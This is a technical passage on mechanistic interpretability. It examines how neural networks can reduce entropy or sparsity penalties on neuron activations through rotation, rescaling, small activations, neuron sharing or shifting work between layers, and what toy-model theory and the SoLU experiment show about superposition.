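The nonlinearity gets the same inputs as before. The new output matrix and bias rotate its output, and adding the rotated output to $Rh$ gives $R$ times the old stream. The same holds at every later layer, including attention layers, and $UR^\top$ undoes the rotation at the end.

The assumption about $\gamma$ holds for RMSNorm, a common normalization layer that divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant:

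$$\gamma(Rh) = \sqrt d\,\frac{Rh}{\lVert Rh\rVert} = R\,\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} = R\,\gamma(h)$$

Many implementations also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$. Unequal gains depend on the axes, since $\operatorname{diag}(g)R$ generally differs from $R\operatorname{diag}(g)$. But a matrix always follows the gains, so we can replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}\operatorname{diag}(g)$ and set every gain to 1. *QuaRot* (2024) absorbs the gains this way before rotating a language model so that 4-bit numbers can store its activations.

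LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This multiplies the vector by $M = I - \frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, which removes its component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. A rotation commutes with this step only if it maps $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ to itself or its negative. In 1,000 dimensions, such rotations still have 498,501 of the 499,500 free angles. Ashkboos and colleagues recover the rest by moving the subtraction into the embeddings and output matrices. Everything written to the stream then has mean zero, so the LayerNorm reduces to an RMSNorm and any rotation is allowed.

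Rotating the stream can therefore reduce a penalty on its coordinates to the lowest value any rotation allows, without changing the predictions. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), a network at the global minimum of prediction loss plus entropy penalty must already be at a rotation with the lowest entropy penalty, because otherwise rotating the stream would lower the total. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and as *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) notes, this sum doesn't change when we multiply a matrix by an orthogonal one. So once the gains are absorbed, rotating the stream doesn't change the weight decay penalty either.

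*ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must still share one rotation, because each layer adds to the same stream. Ashkboos and colleagues found that activations were not aligned across blocks, so they used a separate rotation for each block. This required an extra matrix in every skip connection, which a standard transformer doesn't have. In a standard transformer, rotation can therefore lower a penalty applied at every layer only as far as a single compromise rotation allows.

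Gradient descent may not find a lower-penalty network with identical outputs, even though one exists. Ashkboos and colleagues compute their rotations after training, as does *La RoSA* (2025), which uses the same invariance to make activations sparser.

The nonlinearity in an MLP layer prevents this free rotation. Take two neurons with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the two inputs (1, 0) and (1, −1). ReLU turns both into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs clockwise by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, −0.71) and (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns these into (0.71, 0) and (0, 0). Later layers now receive two different vectors, and no single matrix can map both back to (1, 0).

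*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the invertible matrices that can pass through a nonlinearity, meaning that applying the matrix before the nonlinearity has the same effect as applying some matrix after it. For ReLU, these are exactly the matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, while for the sigmoid only reorderings work. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, also allows at most reordering and scaling.

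Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the inputs to one nonlinearity, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering with rescaling. An entropy penalty on MLP neurons can still change how features line up with those neurons, but this also changes what the network computes, which can increase the prediction loss.

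Rotation is the only one of the five constructions that can make the activations easier to interpret. It doesn't remove any superposition, but it can align features with the axes, as the 45-degree turn does for "dog" and "French", and aligned features are easier to read one neuron at a time.

### Shrinking activations and enlarging the next weights

ReLU has the property that $\operatorname{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. Suppose a neuron has input weights $w$, bias $b$ and output weights $v$. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the resulting symmetry:

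$$(w,\; b,\; v) \to (\alpha w,\; \alpha b,\; v/\alpha)$$

Multiplying a neuron's activation by $\alpha$ and dividing its output weights by $\alpha$ leaves its contribution to the stream unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an activation of 4 becomes 0.04 and an output weight of 1 becomes 100. Their product is still 4, but the L1 penalty on the activation falls by 99%.

Per-token entropy doesn't change if all neurons shrink by the same factor, because the factor cancels in the shares, but uneven shrinking can lower it. For example, two neurons with activations (1, 1) score 1 bit with absolute shares. Shrinking the second activation to 0.001 and enlarging that neuron's output weights a thousandfold lowers the score to 0.01 bits without changing the function the network computes. Neither kind of rescaling changes context entropy, because the factor cancels within each neuron and never moves an activation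 across zero. Shrinking does lower differential marginal entropy, which depends on scale, and it can lower marginal entropy with fixed bins, because smaller activations occupy fewer bins.

Weight decay limits this construction. For a neuron whose input and output weight vectors both have length 1, the squared weights sum to 2. Shrinking the activation tenfold and enlarging the output weights tenfold to compensate raises the sum to about 100. The residual stream needs no such compensation. Multiplying every embedding, output matrix and output bias by 0.1 shrinks the whole stream tenfold, but RMSNorm restores the length before anything reads it, so the predictions stay the same. This change also reduces the weight decay penalty, so an L1 penalty on the raw residual stream achieves very little by itself.

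Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse autoencoder could reduce its L1 penalty without limit by scaling its code down and its decoder weights up, so they fix every decoder column at length 1. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that papers comparing autoencoders should report the decoder norms, since an entry of 1 may have different effects in different dictionaries. *Representation Learning* (2012) raises an earlier form of this concern, warning that when autoencoders are made sparse by pushing the hidden biases down, the weights could compensate.

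Even with fixed decoder norms, the L1 penalty makes activations too small. In the one-feature example that Rajamanoharan and colleagues give, the true strength is 1 and the autoencoder chooses an activation $f$ to minimize

$$(1 - f)^2 + f$$

At the minimum, $f = 0.5$, the penalty has halved and the reconstruction is half as strong as it should be, but the same feature is active. This effect is called shrinkage and has been measured in autoencoders trained on language models. These measurements are direct evidence that optimization lowers a magnitude penalty partly by reducing magnitudes, though an autoencoder with fixed decoder norms can't restore the lost strength as a full network could.

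Shrinkage is not all that happens in language models, however. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, add an L1 penalty to the MLP layers, which in their models have a gated form:

$$h = (xW_u) \odot \operatorname{ReLU}(xW_g), \qquad y = hW_d$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Dividing $W_u$ by 100 and multiplying $W_d$ by 100 would cut the penalty on $h$ by 99% and leave $y$ unchanged. But rescaling by a positive factor can't turn a nonzero activation into zero, and Cetin and colleagues report that more than 99% of activations became zero, with a negligible effect on downstream task performance. The penalty must therefore have changed which neurons fire. Some rescaling could also have happened, and comparing the size of $W_d$ with and without the penalty could check this.

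Work on compression provides the clearest case of a language model's weights compensating for a limit on its activations. A few coordinates in language models, called outlier channels, have values far larger than the rest, which makes it hard to store activations in 4 bits. In *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 1 billion parameters whose layer inputs were clipped to a learned range and rounded to 4 bits. It predicted text about as well as an ordinary model, but the outliers had moved into the matching rows of the weight matrices, and rounding the weights to 4 bits afterwards made the predictions noticeably worse. Penalizing the weights directly led to much worse performance or unstable training, while penalizing heavy tails in each layer's output worked better. The experiment limited the range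 of the activations, not their entropy, so it shows only that training can find this kind of compensation at a realistic scale.

### Keeping information in small activations

Entropy computed from each neuron's share of the activity is barely affected by neurons that are far less active than the most active one. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 and 99 others have activations of 0.001. With absolute values, the first neuron has 1/1.099, or 91%, of the activity. It contributes 0.12 bits and the other 99 contribute 0.91, for a total of 1.03 bits. With squares, the other 99 have about 0.01% of the activity, and the entropy is 0.002 bits. A set of 100 equally active neurons scores 6.64 bits under either definition.

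More generally, if one neuron is at 1 and $n$ others are at a small value $\varepsilon$, the squared form is approximately

$$H_{\text{token}} \approx n\varepsilon^2\left(\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + 1.44\right)$$

This goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, but the tail keeps its information if the next layer's weights grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Ordinary rounding doesn't erase that information, because floating-point numbers store 0.001 with about the same relative precision as 1. Added noise of a fixed size would erase it.

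The loud neuron doesn't have to do anything useful. A ReLU neuron with zero input weights, a bias of 1,000 and zero output weights has an activation of 1,000 on every token and adds nothing to the residual stream. If the other 99 neurons are at 1, the shares are the same as in the previous example, and the squared entropy is again 0.002 bits. Those 99 neurons do all of the computation but barely affect the entropy, so their features can overlap in any way. An L1 penalty would penalize the idle neuron heavily. But if we shrink the whole layer's activations a thousandfold and enlarge the next weights to match, the L1 total falls to 1.099, of which the other 99 neurons contribute only 0.099.

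A neuron's context entropy depends on whether it is computed from how strongly the neuron activates or how often. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on French text and 0.001 on text in seven other languages. If its average activation in each language is used for the shares, its context entropy is 0.08 bits, close to the 0 bits of a neuron that activates only on French. LAPE is computed from how often the activation is above zero, so it is 3 bits, the maximum for eight languages.

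Small activations are common in ordinary models. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that current models typically use smooth nonlinearities such as GELU or SiLU and have no activations that are exactly zero. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) studies methods that set every activation below a threshold to zero, and warns that representations may become unstable when a large share is removed. So small activations can carry information the model uses, but these models had no entropy penalty, and the result doesn't show that a penalty would push more information into small activations. A direct test would zero the small activations in one model trained with the penalty and one trained without it, then compare how much each model's performance drops. A normalization layer can amplify small activations even without larger weights, which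 is the worry about the LayerNorm that follows SoLU.

### Sharing a neuron between features that never meet

Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer of 100 neurons in which each neuron represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, two kinds of text that don't occur together. If one feature is present at a time, one neuron fires and the per-token entropy is 0 bits, even though the layer represents 200 features. The two features on a neuron point in the same direction, so their overlap is 1, compared with 0.31 for neighbouring features in the regular pentagon.

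Later layers can still tell the features apart if the residual stream carries a separate signal $p$ that is 1 in Python code and 0 in novels. With $a$ as the shared neuron's activation, a later neuron can compute

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(a + p - 1)$$

This is 1 when the shared neuron fires in Python code, and 0 when it fires in a novel or is silent in Python code. A second neuron with $1 - p$ in place of $p$ recovers the romance feature. The signal has to be outside the penalized layer, or weak within it, because another neuron firing at full strength in that layer would raise the per-token entropy to 1 bit.

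An L1 penalty, a limit on the number of active neurons and per-token entropy all give the shared layer the same score as a layer with 200 single-purpose neurons. Summed marginal entropy gives the shared layer a lower, and so better, score. If each feature is present on 5% of tokens, two separate on/off neurons have a total entropy of 0.57 bits, while one shared neuron is on for 10% of tokens and has 0.47 bits. Context entropy can detect the sharing if its categories separate Python code from novels, because a neuron that fires equally often in both then has a context entropy of 1 bit.

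Sharing neurons does the network little harm because the features rarely occur together. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. Alternating interference happens when one of two overlapping features is present and later layers must not mistake it for the other. Simultaneous interference happens when both are present, and is harder for a nonlinearity to resolve. For two independent features that each occur on 1% of tokens, exactly one is present on 1.98% of tokens and both on 0.01%. Features that exclude each other never interfere simultaneously. The usual loss for next-token prediction can even be lower when features share neurons, and this argument can be made precise in small models.

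Trained language models share neurons in this way even without an entropy penalty. Gurnee and colleagues looked in the Pythia models for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security". Compound words exclude one another because only one two-word sequence can end at a given token. Many neurons looked nearly perfect on a test set that contrasted a compound with its separate words, but on ordinary text they fired for many unrelated phrases. A reader who checks only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can miss this. For one such neuron, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

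The same models often use several shared neurons together to represent a concept. Three neurons responded to "social security" and each also responded to other phrases, but the sum of their activations separated the compound from every other combination the researchers tested. Three equally active neurons have a per-token entropy of 1.58 bits, so an entropy penalty would discourage this arrangement. The model could lower the penalty by giving the compound its own neuron, or by moving towards the Python-and-romance arrangement, in which one neuron is active and a signal elsewhere indicates its meaning.

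### Moving the work to another layer

A penalty on one layer has no direct effect on the rest of the network. Suppose the third MLP layer computes a function $f$ and the fourth adds nothing. Leaving attention aside,

$$h^{(3)} = h^{(2)} + f(h^{(2)}), \qquad h^{(4)} = h^{(3)}$$

If only the third layer has a penalty, we can move its weights to the fourth:

$$h^{(3)} = h^{(2)}, \qquad h^{(4)} = h^{(3)} + f(h^{(3)})$$

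The stream after the fourth layer is $h^{(2)} + f(h^{(2)})$ in both cases. The third layer can now have no active neurons, or one constant neuron with zero output weights if the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Every entropy of that layer falls to zero, including the joint entropy, so using a rotation-invariant measure doesn't prevent this. The features overlap in the fourth layer exactly as they did in the third.

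A real network rarely has an idle layer, so moving work from a penalized MLP layer to a later, unpenalized one would usually displace other computation. Any attention layer between the two would also lose access to the result, and the prediction loss would probably rise. Penalizing every MLP layer prevents this move, but information can still go into attention or the weights. The closest example from training is the outliers that Nrusimha and colleagues traced into the weight matrices, although these were a few large values, not a set of concepts.

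Some overlap remains outside the MLP layers even if the penalty works perfectly inside them. The smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer but only 512 dimensions in its residual stream. Even if each neuron stands for a single concept, the output matrix still assigns each neuron a direction in the stream. At most 512 nonzero directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of the concepts overlap in the stream unless at least three quarters of the neurons write nothing to it.

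## Small models in which the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so a fall in its neuron entropy is hard to interpret. With small models, researchers can instead generate the data from features they have chosen, then check whether each neuron responds to only one of them. The result depends mostly on the number of neurons per feature and the training loss.

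### An energy cost can align neurons with factors

The best case for neuron-level penalties comes from a theorem by Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. A layer of neurons represents several independent factors $e_k$, such as an object's size and colour, by the linear code

$$z = Me + b$$

Row $j$ of the matrix $M$ holds the weights of neuron $j$. Every factor has mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. No activation may be negative, and the variances of the neurons must add up to a fixed number $C$, so energy, the average of $\lVert z\rVert^2$, can't be reduced by silencing the whole layer. The lowest-energy codes that satisfy both constraints have at most one nonzero weight in each row, so each neuron responds to at most one factor.

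The proof is short. Independent factors can all reach their extremes on the same input, so neuron $j$ needs a bias of at least $a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$ to stay non-negative. Adding the squared biases to the variances gives

$$E\lVert z\rVert^2 = \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only if no neuron mixes factors. For two factors spread uniformly between −1 and 1, a code with one factor per neuron has an energy of 2.67. Rotating it by 45 degrees and raising the biases to keep it non-negative increases the energy to 4.67. The energy therefore depends on the axes, and the orientation with the lowest energy is also the most readable.

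A second theorem covers networks that must reconstruct data in which the factors arrive already mixed. It holds if the mixing keeps the factors at right angles and the readout weights have a fixed total size. A later correction to the paper added the condition that the code must be linear, because the theorem is false without it. The counterexample has the same two uniform factors and four neurons. It mixes the factors into $u = (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$, and gives the positive and negative parts of each mixture their own neurons:

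$$z = \big(\max(u,0),\ \max(v,0),\ \max(-u,0),\ \max(-v,0)\big)$$

Every neuron responds to both factors, yet the energy is 0.67, half that of the best linear code. Splitting the unmixed factors in the same way also gives an energy of 0.67, since a rotation preserves $u^2 + v^2$. Minimising energy therefore no longer favours either orientation once a network can split signals like this. This is a serious restriction because ReLU networks can do so. Whittington and colleagues found in simulations that nonlinear networks often learn one factor per neuron, but the evidence for these networks is only empirical.

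### Sparsity penalties are a different case

These theorems are about energy, not entropy or sparsity. When Whittington and colleagues instead tested an L1 penalty on independent, uniformly distributed factors, it did not separate them. This is because two uniform factors fill a square, while an L1 penalty favours activations that fit inside a diamond, which is a square turned by 45 degrees.

For neurons that can be negative, a direct calculation shows the same preference in per-token entropy.

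| Average over tokens | One factor per neuron | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Two uniform factors: L1 penalty | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Two uniform factors: per-token entropy (bits) | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Two on/off features, each on 10% of the time: L1 penalty | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Two on/off features, each on 10% of the time: per-token entropy (bits, silent tokens left out) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Both penalties favour mixing when the factors are always present to some degree, and separation when they are rare. Most concepts in text are rare, so the on/off rows probably resemble language models more closely. But properties such as sentence length and position in the document have some value on every token, and a sparsity penalty could push a network to mix them.

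Whittington and colleagues also prove a version for categories, where exactly one of several equally likely alternatives is present. If the readout has a fixed size and keeps the categories equally distinct, each neuron in a lowest-energy non-negative code responds to at most one category. In their simulations with six categories, an L1 penalty produced the same separation.

### Which combinations of factors occur

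The theorem holds under a weaker assumption than independence. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for each neuron to encode a single factor in a linear autoencoder with non-negative activations and a penalty on energy and weights. The condition depends mainly on whether the factors can take their extreme values at the same time.

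The bias again explains why the optimal code can depend on which combinations of values occur. Suppose two uncorrelated factors each have mean 0 and a lowest value of −1. Separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, for a total squared bias of 2. A neuron that adds the factors needs a bias of 2 if both can be at −1 on the same input. Its squared bias is then 4, so separate neurons have the lower total. If that combination never occurs and the sum never falls below −1.2, the squared bias is only 1.44, and mixing has the lower total. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which deleting one data point switched the optimal code from separate to mixed.

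This sensitivity depends on requiring perfect reconstruction. When the network can trade accuracy against energy, it ignores combinations that are rare enough. The broader pattern still held in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network had to output which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing corner combinations from the training data made neurons respond to both variables. Removing other combinations, or adding correlations while keeping the corners, caused much less of this mixing.

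A penalty on average squared activation discourages two features from sharing a neuron if they sometimes occur together, but not if they never do. Suppose two on/off features are each on for 10% of tokens. If they are never on together, a neuron that fires for either has an average squared activation of 0.2, the same as the total for two separate neurons. If they are independent, their activations sometimes add, and the shared neuron's average rises to 0.22.

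*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the condition to factors whose directions in the data are not at right angles. This brings the theory closer to real networks but weakens the case that factors align with neurons. When two factors' directions in the data overlap, the penalty on weights encourages their encodings to overlap too, and the best code can mix factors that it would otherwise separate.

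### Why the theorems stop at one feature per neuron

The first theorem sets no minimum number of neurons, but it doesn't require the layer to represent every factor. A single active neuron that carries one factor can reach the lowest energy. The reconstruction theorems do require every factor, so they need at least as many neurons as factors. Exact linear reconstruction requires $WM = D$, where $W$ is the readout and $D$ contains the directions of $k$ independent factors in the data. $D$ has rank $k$, and the rank of $WM$ can't exceed the number of neurons. With fewer neurons than factors, no linear code reconstructs the data exactly, so the optimum in these theorems doesn't exist. The 2026 extension has the same limit because it requires a mixing matrix with full column rank.

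If the network may make errors, it can either ignore some features or let them overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that some neurons must be polysemantic if the network keeps every feature. The network can still represent one feature per neuron, the arrangement that the theorems favour, but only if it drops the remaining features.

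Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in the small networks that produced the pentagon. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features to $h = Wx$, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, and reconstructs them as

$$x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature. When one feature at a time is present at full strength, it becomes

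$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\operatorname{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the loss from interference, which the ReLU makes zero for any pair of features whose dot product is negative, or small enough for a negative bias to cancel. Without the ReLU, interference of either sign adds to the loss, and storing more features than the network has dimensions never lowers it.

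Two equally important features in one dimension are enough to show the trade-off. The network can store the first feature exactly and always guess the average for the second. Or it can store both in opposite directions, as $h = x_1 - x_2$, which works perfectly unless both are present. With unit weights and no bias, direct calculation gives these expected losses:

| How often each feature is present | Store one, guess the other | Store both in opposite directions |
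|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Overlap has the lower loss whenever each feature is present less than 57% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances and found a sharp switch between such solutions, which matched their calculations. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share dimensions as the data became sparser. They shared them in opposite pairs at first, and in the sparsest data all the features overlapped.

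This result weakens the intuition behind entropy penalties. When features are rare, neurons can be sparse, but superposition also causes little interference. Sparse neurons and superposition can occur together. Suppose a layer with signed activations represents two features in opposite directions along each neuron's axis. A token with one feature present then has one active neuron and a per-token entropy of 0 bits, even though every dimension holds two features.

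Nothing in these networks pushes the pairs onto the axes, because the compressed layer has no nonlinearity and so no privileged basis. With a ReLU on that layer, a single neuron could no longer hold an opposite pair, since the ReLU would erase the negative feature. "French" at (0.71, −0.71) would lose its second coordinate. Features would have to lie in non-negative directions, where two features are at right angles only if they share no neuron. This favors separate neurons while the network has enough of them. Elhage and colleagues report that both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can form in their toy models.

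Their networks can also compute with overlapping features, for instance by taking absolute values. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Adler and Shavit later proved that for a broad class of tasks, computing $m$ outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m\log m}$ neurons, many more than storing the features takes. The bound still allows far more outputs than neurons.

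### Making neurons monosemantic at no cost in loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) showed in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that features can align almost completely with neurons when a network has a privileged basis and plenty of neurons. They generated 512 features, each present 1/64 of the time, so that about eight were present at once. They used a fixed random matrix to compress these into a 64-dimensional input. A network with one hidden layer, whose width they could vary independently, had to recover all 512 features. Most experiments used ReLU neurons.

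Because the features are known, a simple score shows how specialized each neuron is. It divides the neuron's activation for its strongest feature by the sum of its activations for all features, each presented alone at strength 1:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0, h_i(F_j))}$$

A neuron that fires equally for two features scores 0.5. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. The score is similar to a context entropy that uses the true features as categories, and both measures reach their ideal values when a neuron fires for only one feature.

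The first experiment with 1,024 hidden neurons varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. All the networks reached the same loss, but some consisted mostly of polysemantic neurons and others mostly of monosemantic ones. In the network with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999 for monosemanticity.

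The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably filter out weak interference from other features. So the researchers started training with all biases near −1. No neuron fires at that level, so there is no gradient. They used a little weight decay to raise the biases until learning began, then turned it off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with no increase in loss. Penalizing activations directly to make them sparse worked about as well.

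This is good evidence that a penalty need not increase the loss. If many solutions have the same loss, even weak pressure on the neurons can lead training to an interpretable one. But the layer had to be wide. With about one neuron per feature or fewer, some neurons had to remain polysemantic, and the number of monosemantic neurons grew with the layer's width. A hidden layer of 1,024 neurons has 16 neurons per input dimension, compared with four in the smallest Pythia model. Making the wide network's weights sparse to save computation increased the loss considerably.

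When a feature had a single neuron, that neuron had to compromise between recovering the feature and ignoring interference that resembled it. With a second neuron, the pair could first classify the signal as probably real or probably interference, then estimate its strength only if it was probably real. Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of roughly 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which together passed along a rough linear copy of the input.

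The results were more mixed for a second task, in which the network had to output absolute values. More monosemantic networks had a lower loss, which favours the method, but negative biases produced such networks reliably only with a high learning rate or less weight decay. In the recovery task, alignment also failed when features were so common that a typical example contained more of them than the input had dimensions.

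The hidden neurons separated the features, but the input to the layer remained in superposition throughout these experiments. It held 512 features in 64 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 0.125.

### How training can make two features share a neuron

According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed that initialization can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has enough capacity for all its features. This is often called incidental polysemanticity because it isn't caused by a shortage of neurons. *Spectral Superposition* explains that random initialization, regularization or noise happens to align several features with one neuron early in training, and gradient descent then reinforces the overlap.

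An L1 penalty can drive this process, as a small autoencoder shows. One feature is present at a time, with strength 1, and feature $i$ produces the hidden activations $W_i$, which may be negative. The network reconstructs the input as $\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the hidden activations, gradient descent changes the weight from feature $i$ to neuron $k$ at the rate

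$$\frac{dW_{ik}}{dt} = 4\big(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)W_{ik} - 4\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,W_{jk} - \lambda\operatorname{sign}(W_{ik})$$

The first term makes every weight grow in proportion to its size until the feature is fully represented. The last term shrinks every weight at the same speed. Large weights therefore grow while small ones vanish, and the neuron with the largest initial weight for a feature is usually the only one left representing it. The middle term pushes features apart, but only if they interfere positively.

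Consider three neurons, two features and $\lambda = 0.4$, with these random starting weights:

$$W_1 = (0.30,\ 0.10,\ 0.05), \qquad W_2 = (-0.30,\ 0.05,\ 0.10)$$

Their dot product is −0.08, so the middle term is zero. For feature 1, the three weights initially change at rates of +0.68, −0.04 and −0.22. The first neuron pulls ahead, and its lead only makes things worse for the others, because the growth term weakens as the feature becomes better represented. Feature 2 follows the same course with the opposite sign. Training ends at about

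$$W_1 = (0.95,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad W_2 = (-0.95,\ 0,\ 0)$$

Both features now occupy the first neuron, and the other two are unused. The ReLU at the output removes the negative interference, so the total loss is exactly what it would be with one feature per neuron, and there is no gradient to separate the features. The L1 penalty caused this concentration. Without it, the weights of each feature would have grown in proportion, and each feature would have stayed spread over all three neurons.

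If the two features had started with the same sign on that neuron, they would have interfered, and the gap between their weights would have widened until the neuron no longer represented the weaker feature. That feature could then be represented by the neuron with its next-largest weight, but only if the penalty had not already reduced that weight to zero. In this example, a weight below 0.1 can never grow.

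Extra neurons make such collisions rarer but don't rule them out. If every feature ends up on the neuron where its initial weight was largest, and half of all collisions have opposite signs, $n$ features in $m$ neurons should produce about $n(n-1)/(4m)$ shared pairs. For 100 features, that is about 25 pairs in 100 neurons and about 2.5 in 1,000 neurons.

The measures of neuron entropy miss the superposition here. Per-token entropy is 0 bits on every token. A context entropy like LAPE, with the two features as its categories, is also 0 for the shared neuron, because the neuron's activation is above zero for only one of them. But the two features have opposite directions, so the layer is in superposition by Elhage and colleagues' formal test, even though two neurons are unused.

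The example needs signed activations and features that don't occur together, since opposite features would cancel. It therefore applies more directly to a residual stream than to ReLU neurons in an MLP layer. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) both accept more generally that polysemantic neurons don't prove a shortage of space. The survey recommends specifying the feature statistics, the permitted readout and the target computation before comparing a case with superposition.

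### One active neuron at a time

The strictest way to enforce low per-token entropy is to allow only one active neuron per token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that training models this way removed superposition, but many neurons were still hard to interpret. The paper concludes that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, and uses sparse autoencoders instead.

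Their explanation relies on the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, which is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together. Each determines a different next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it predicts the next token as well as it can from that neuron's state.

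| | Neuron fires for A | Neuron fires for A or B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it fires | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the right token when it fires | 1 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the right token when it is silent | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average loss | $\tfrac34\log_2 3 = 1.19$ bits | 1 bit |

The first neuron is monosemantic, and the model's prediction is perfect whenever it fires. When it doesn't fire, the model can't distinguish among the three remaining tokens. The second neuron never allows a certain prediction, but it gives a lower loss.

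The example follows a general rule. If $X$ is the next token and $Z$ is the state of the neuron, and each feature determines both, the lowest possible loss is

$$H(X \mid Z) = H(X) - H(Z)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the neuron's marginal entropy, so the loss is lowest when this entropy is highest. An on/off neuron reaches its maximum of 1 bit by firing half of the time. If there are 100 equally common features, a neuron that fires for one of them reduces the loss by only 0.08 bits, while a neuron that fires for any 50 of them reduces it by 1 bit. Penalizing marginal entropy directly counteracts this incentive to fire for many features, but it makes predictions worse.

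The same holds for a wider layer in which exactly one neuron fires. With eight equally likely features and four neurons, assigning two features to each neuron gives a loss of 1 bit. Giving three features their own neurons and assigning the other five to the fourth neuron raises the loss to 1.45 bits. The per-token entropy is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish the layer with three monosemantic neurons from the one with none.

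Bricken and colleagues note that squared error doesn't always create this preference. In the four-feature example, predicting the token as a vector of zeros with a single 1 gives an expected squared error of 0.5 for either neuron. With a small change in the frequencies, so that A occurs 30% of the time and the others share the rest equally, the monosemantic neuron has the lower squared error (0.47 against 0.50) but the higher cross-entropy (1.11 against 0.99 bits). Jermyn and colleagues' networks minimized squared error, so their finding that neurons can be made readable without increasing the loss may not carry over to next-token prediction.

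Whether a neuron for "A or B" involves superposition depends on what the layer represents. If later layers receive only this neuron's output, they have no information that separates A from B, so it is reasonable to say that the layer has stored one broader feature. This is how Bricken and colleagues can say that there is no superposition. If another part of the network carries the information that separates them, as when features of Python code and romance novels share a neuron, both features are available and they share a direction. The word "monosemantic" can hide this difference. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition", and by that usage a layer with one active neuron would count as monosemantic even if every neuron stood for two features.

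The argument assumes that there are fewer neurons than features. With eight neurons for the eight features, one neuron per feature brings the loss to zero, and sharing has no advantage. Mutually exclusive features are also the easiest case for a layer in which only one neuron is active at a time. Ten independent on/off features can occur in 1,024 combinations, and such a layer would need a separate neuron for each combination to record them all. Every neuron would then have an exact meaning, but finding out whether a particular feature was present would require checking 512 neurons.

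## The SoLU experiment: interpretable neurons and a normalization layer

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested a milder form of competition than allowing only one active neuron per token. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they replaced the usual activation function in language models of up to 50 billion parameters with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which makes the neurons in a layer compete. SoLU alone made neurons easier to interpret but made the models worse at predicting text. Adding a normalization layer restored the models' performance, but it may also have restored the features that SoLU had suppressed.

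### How the neurons compete

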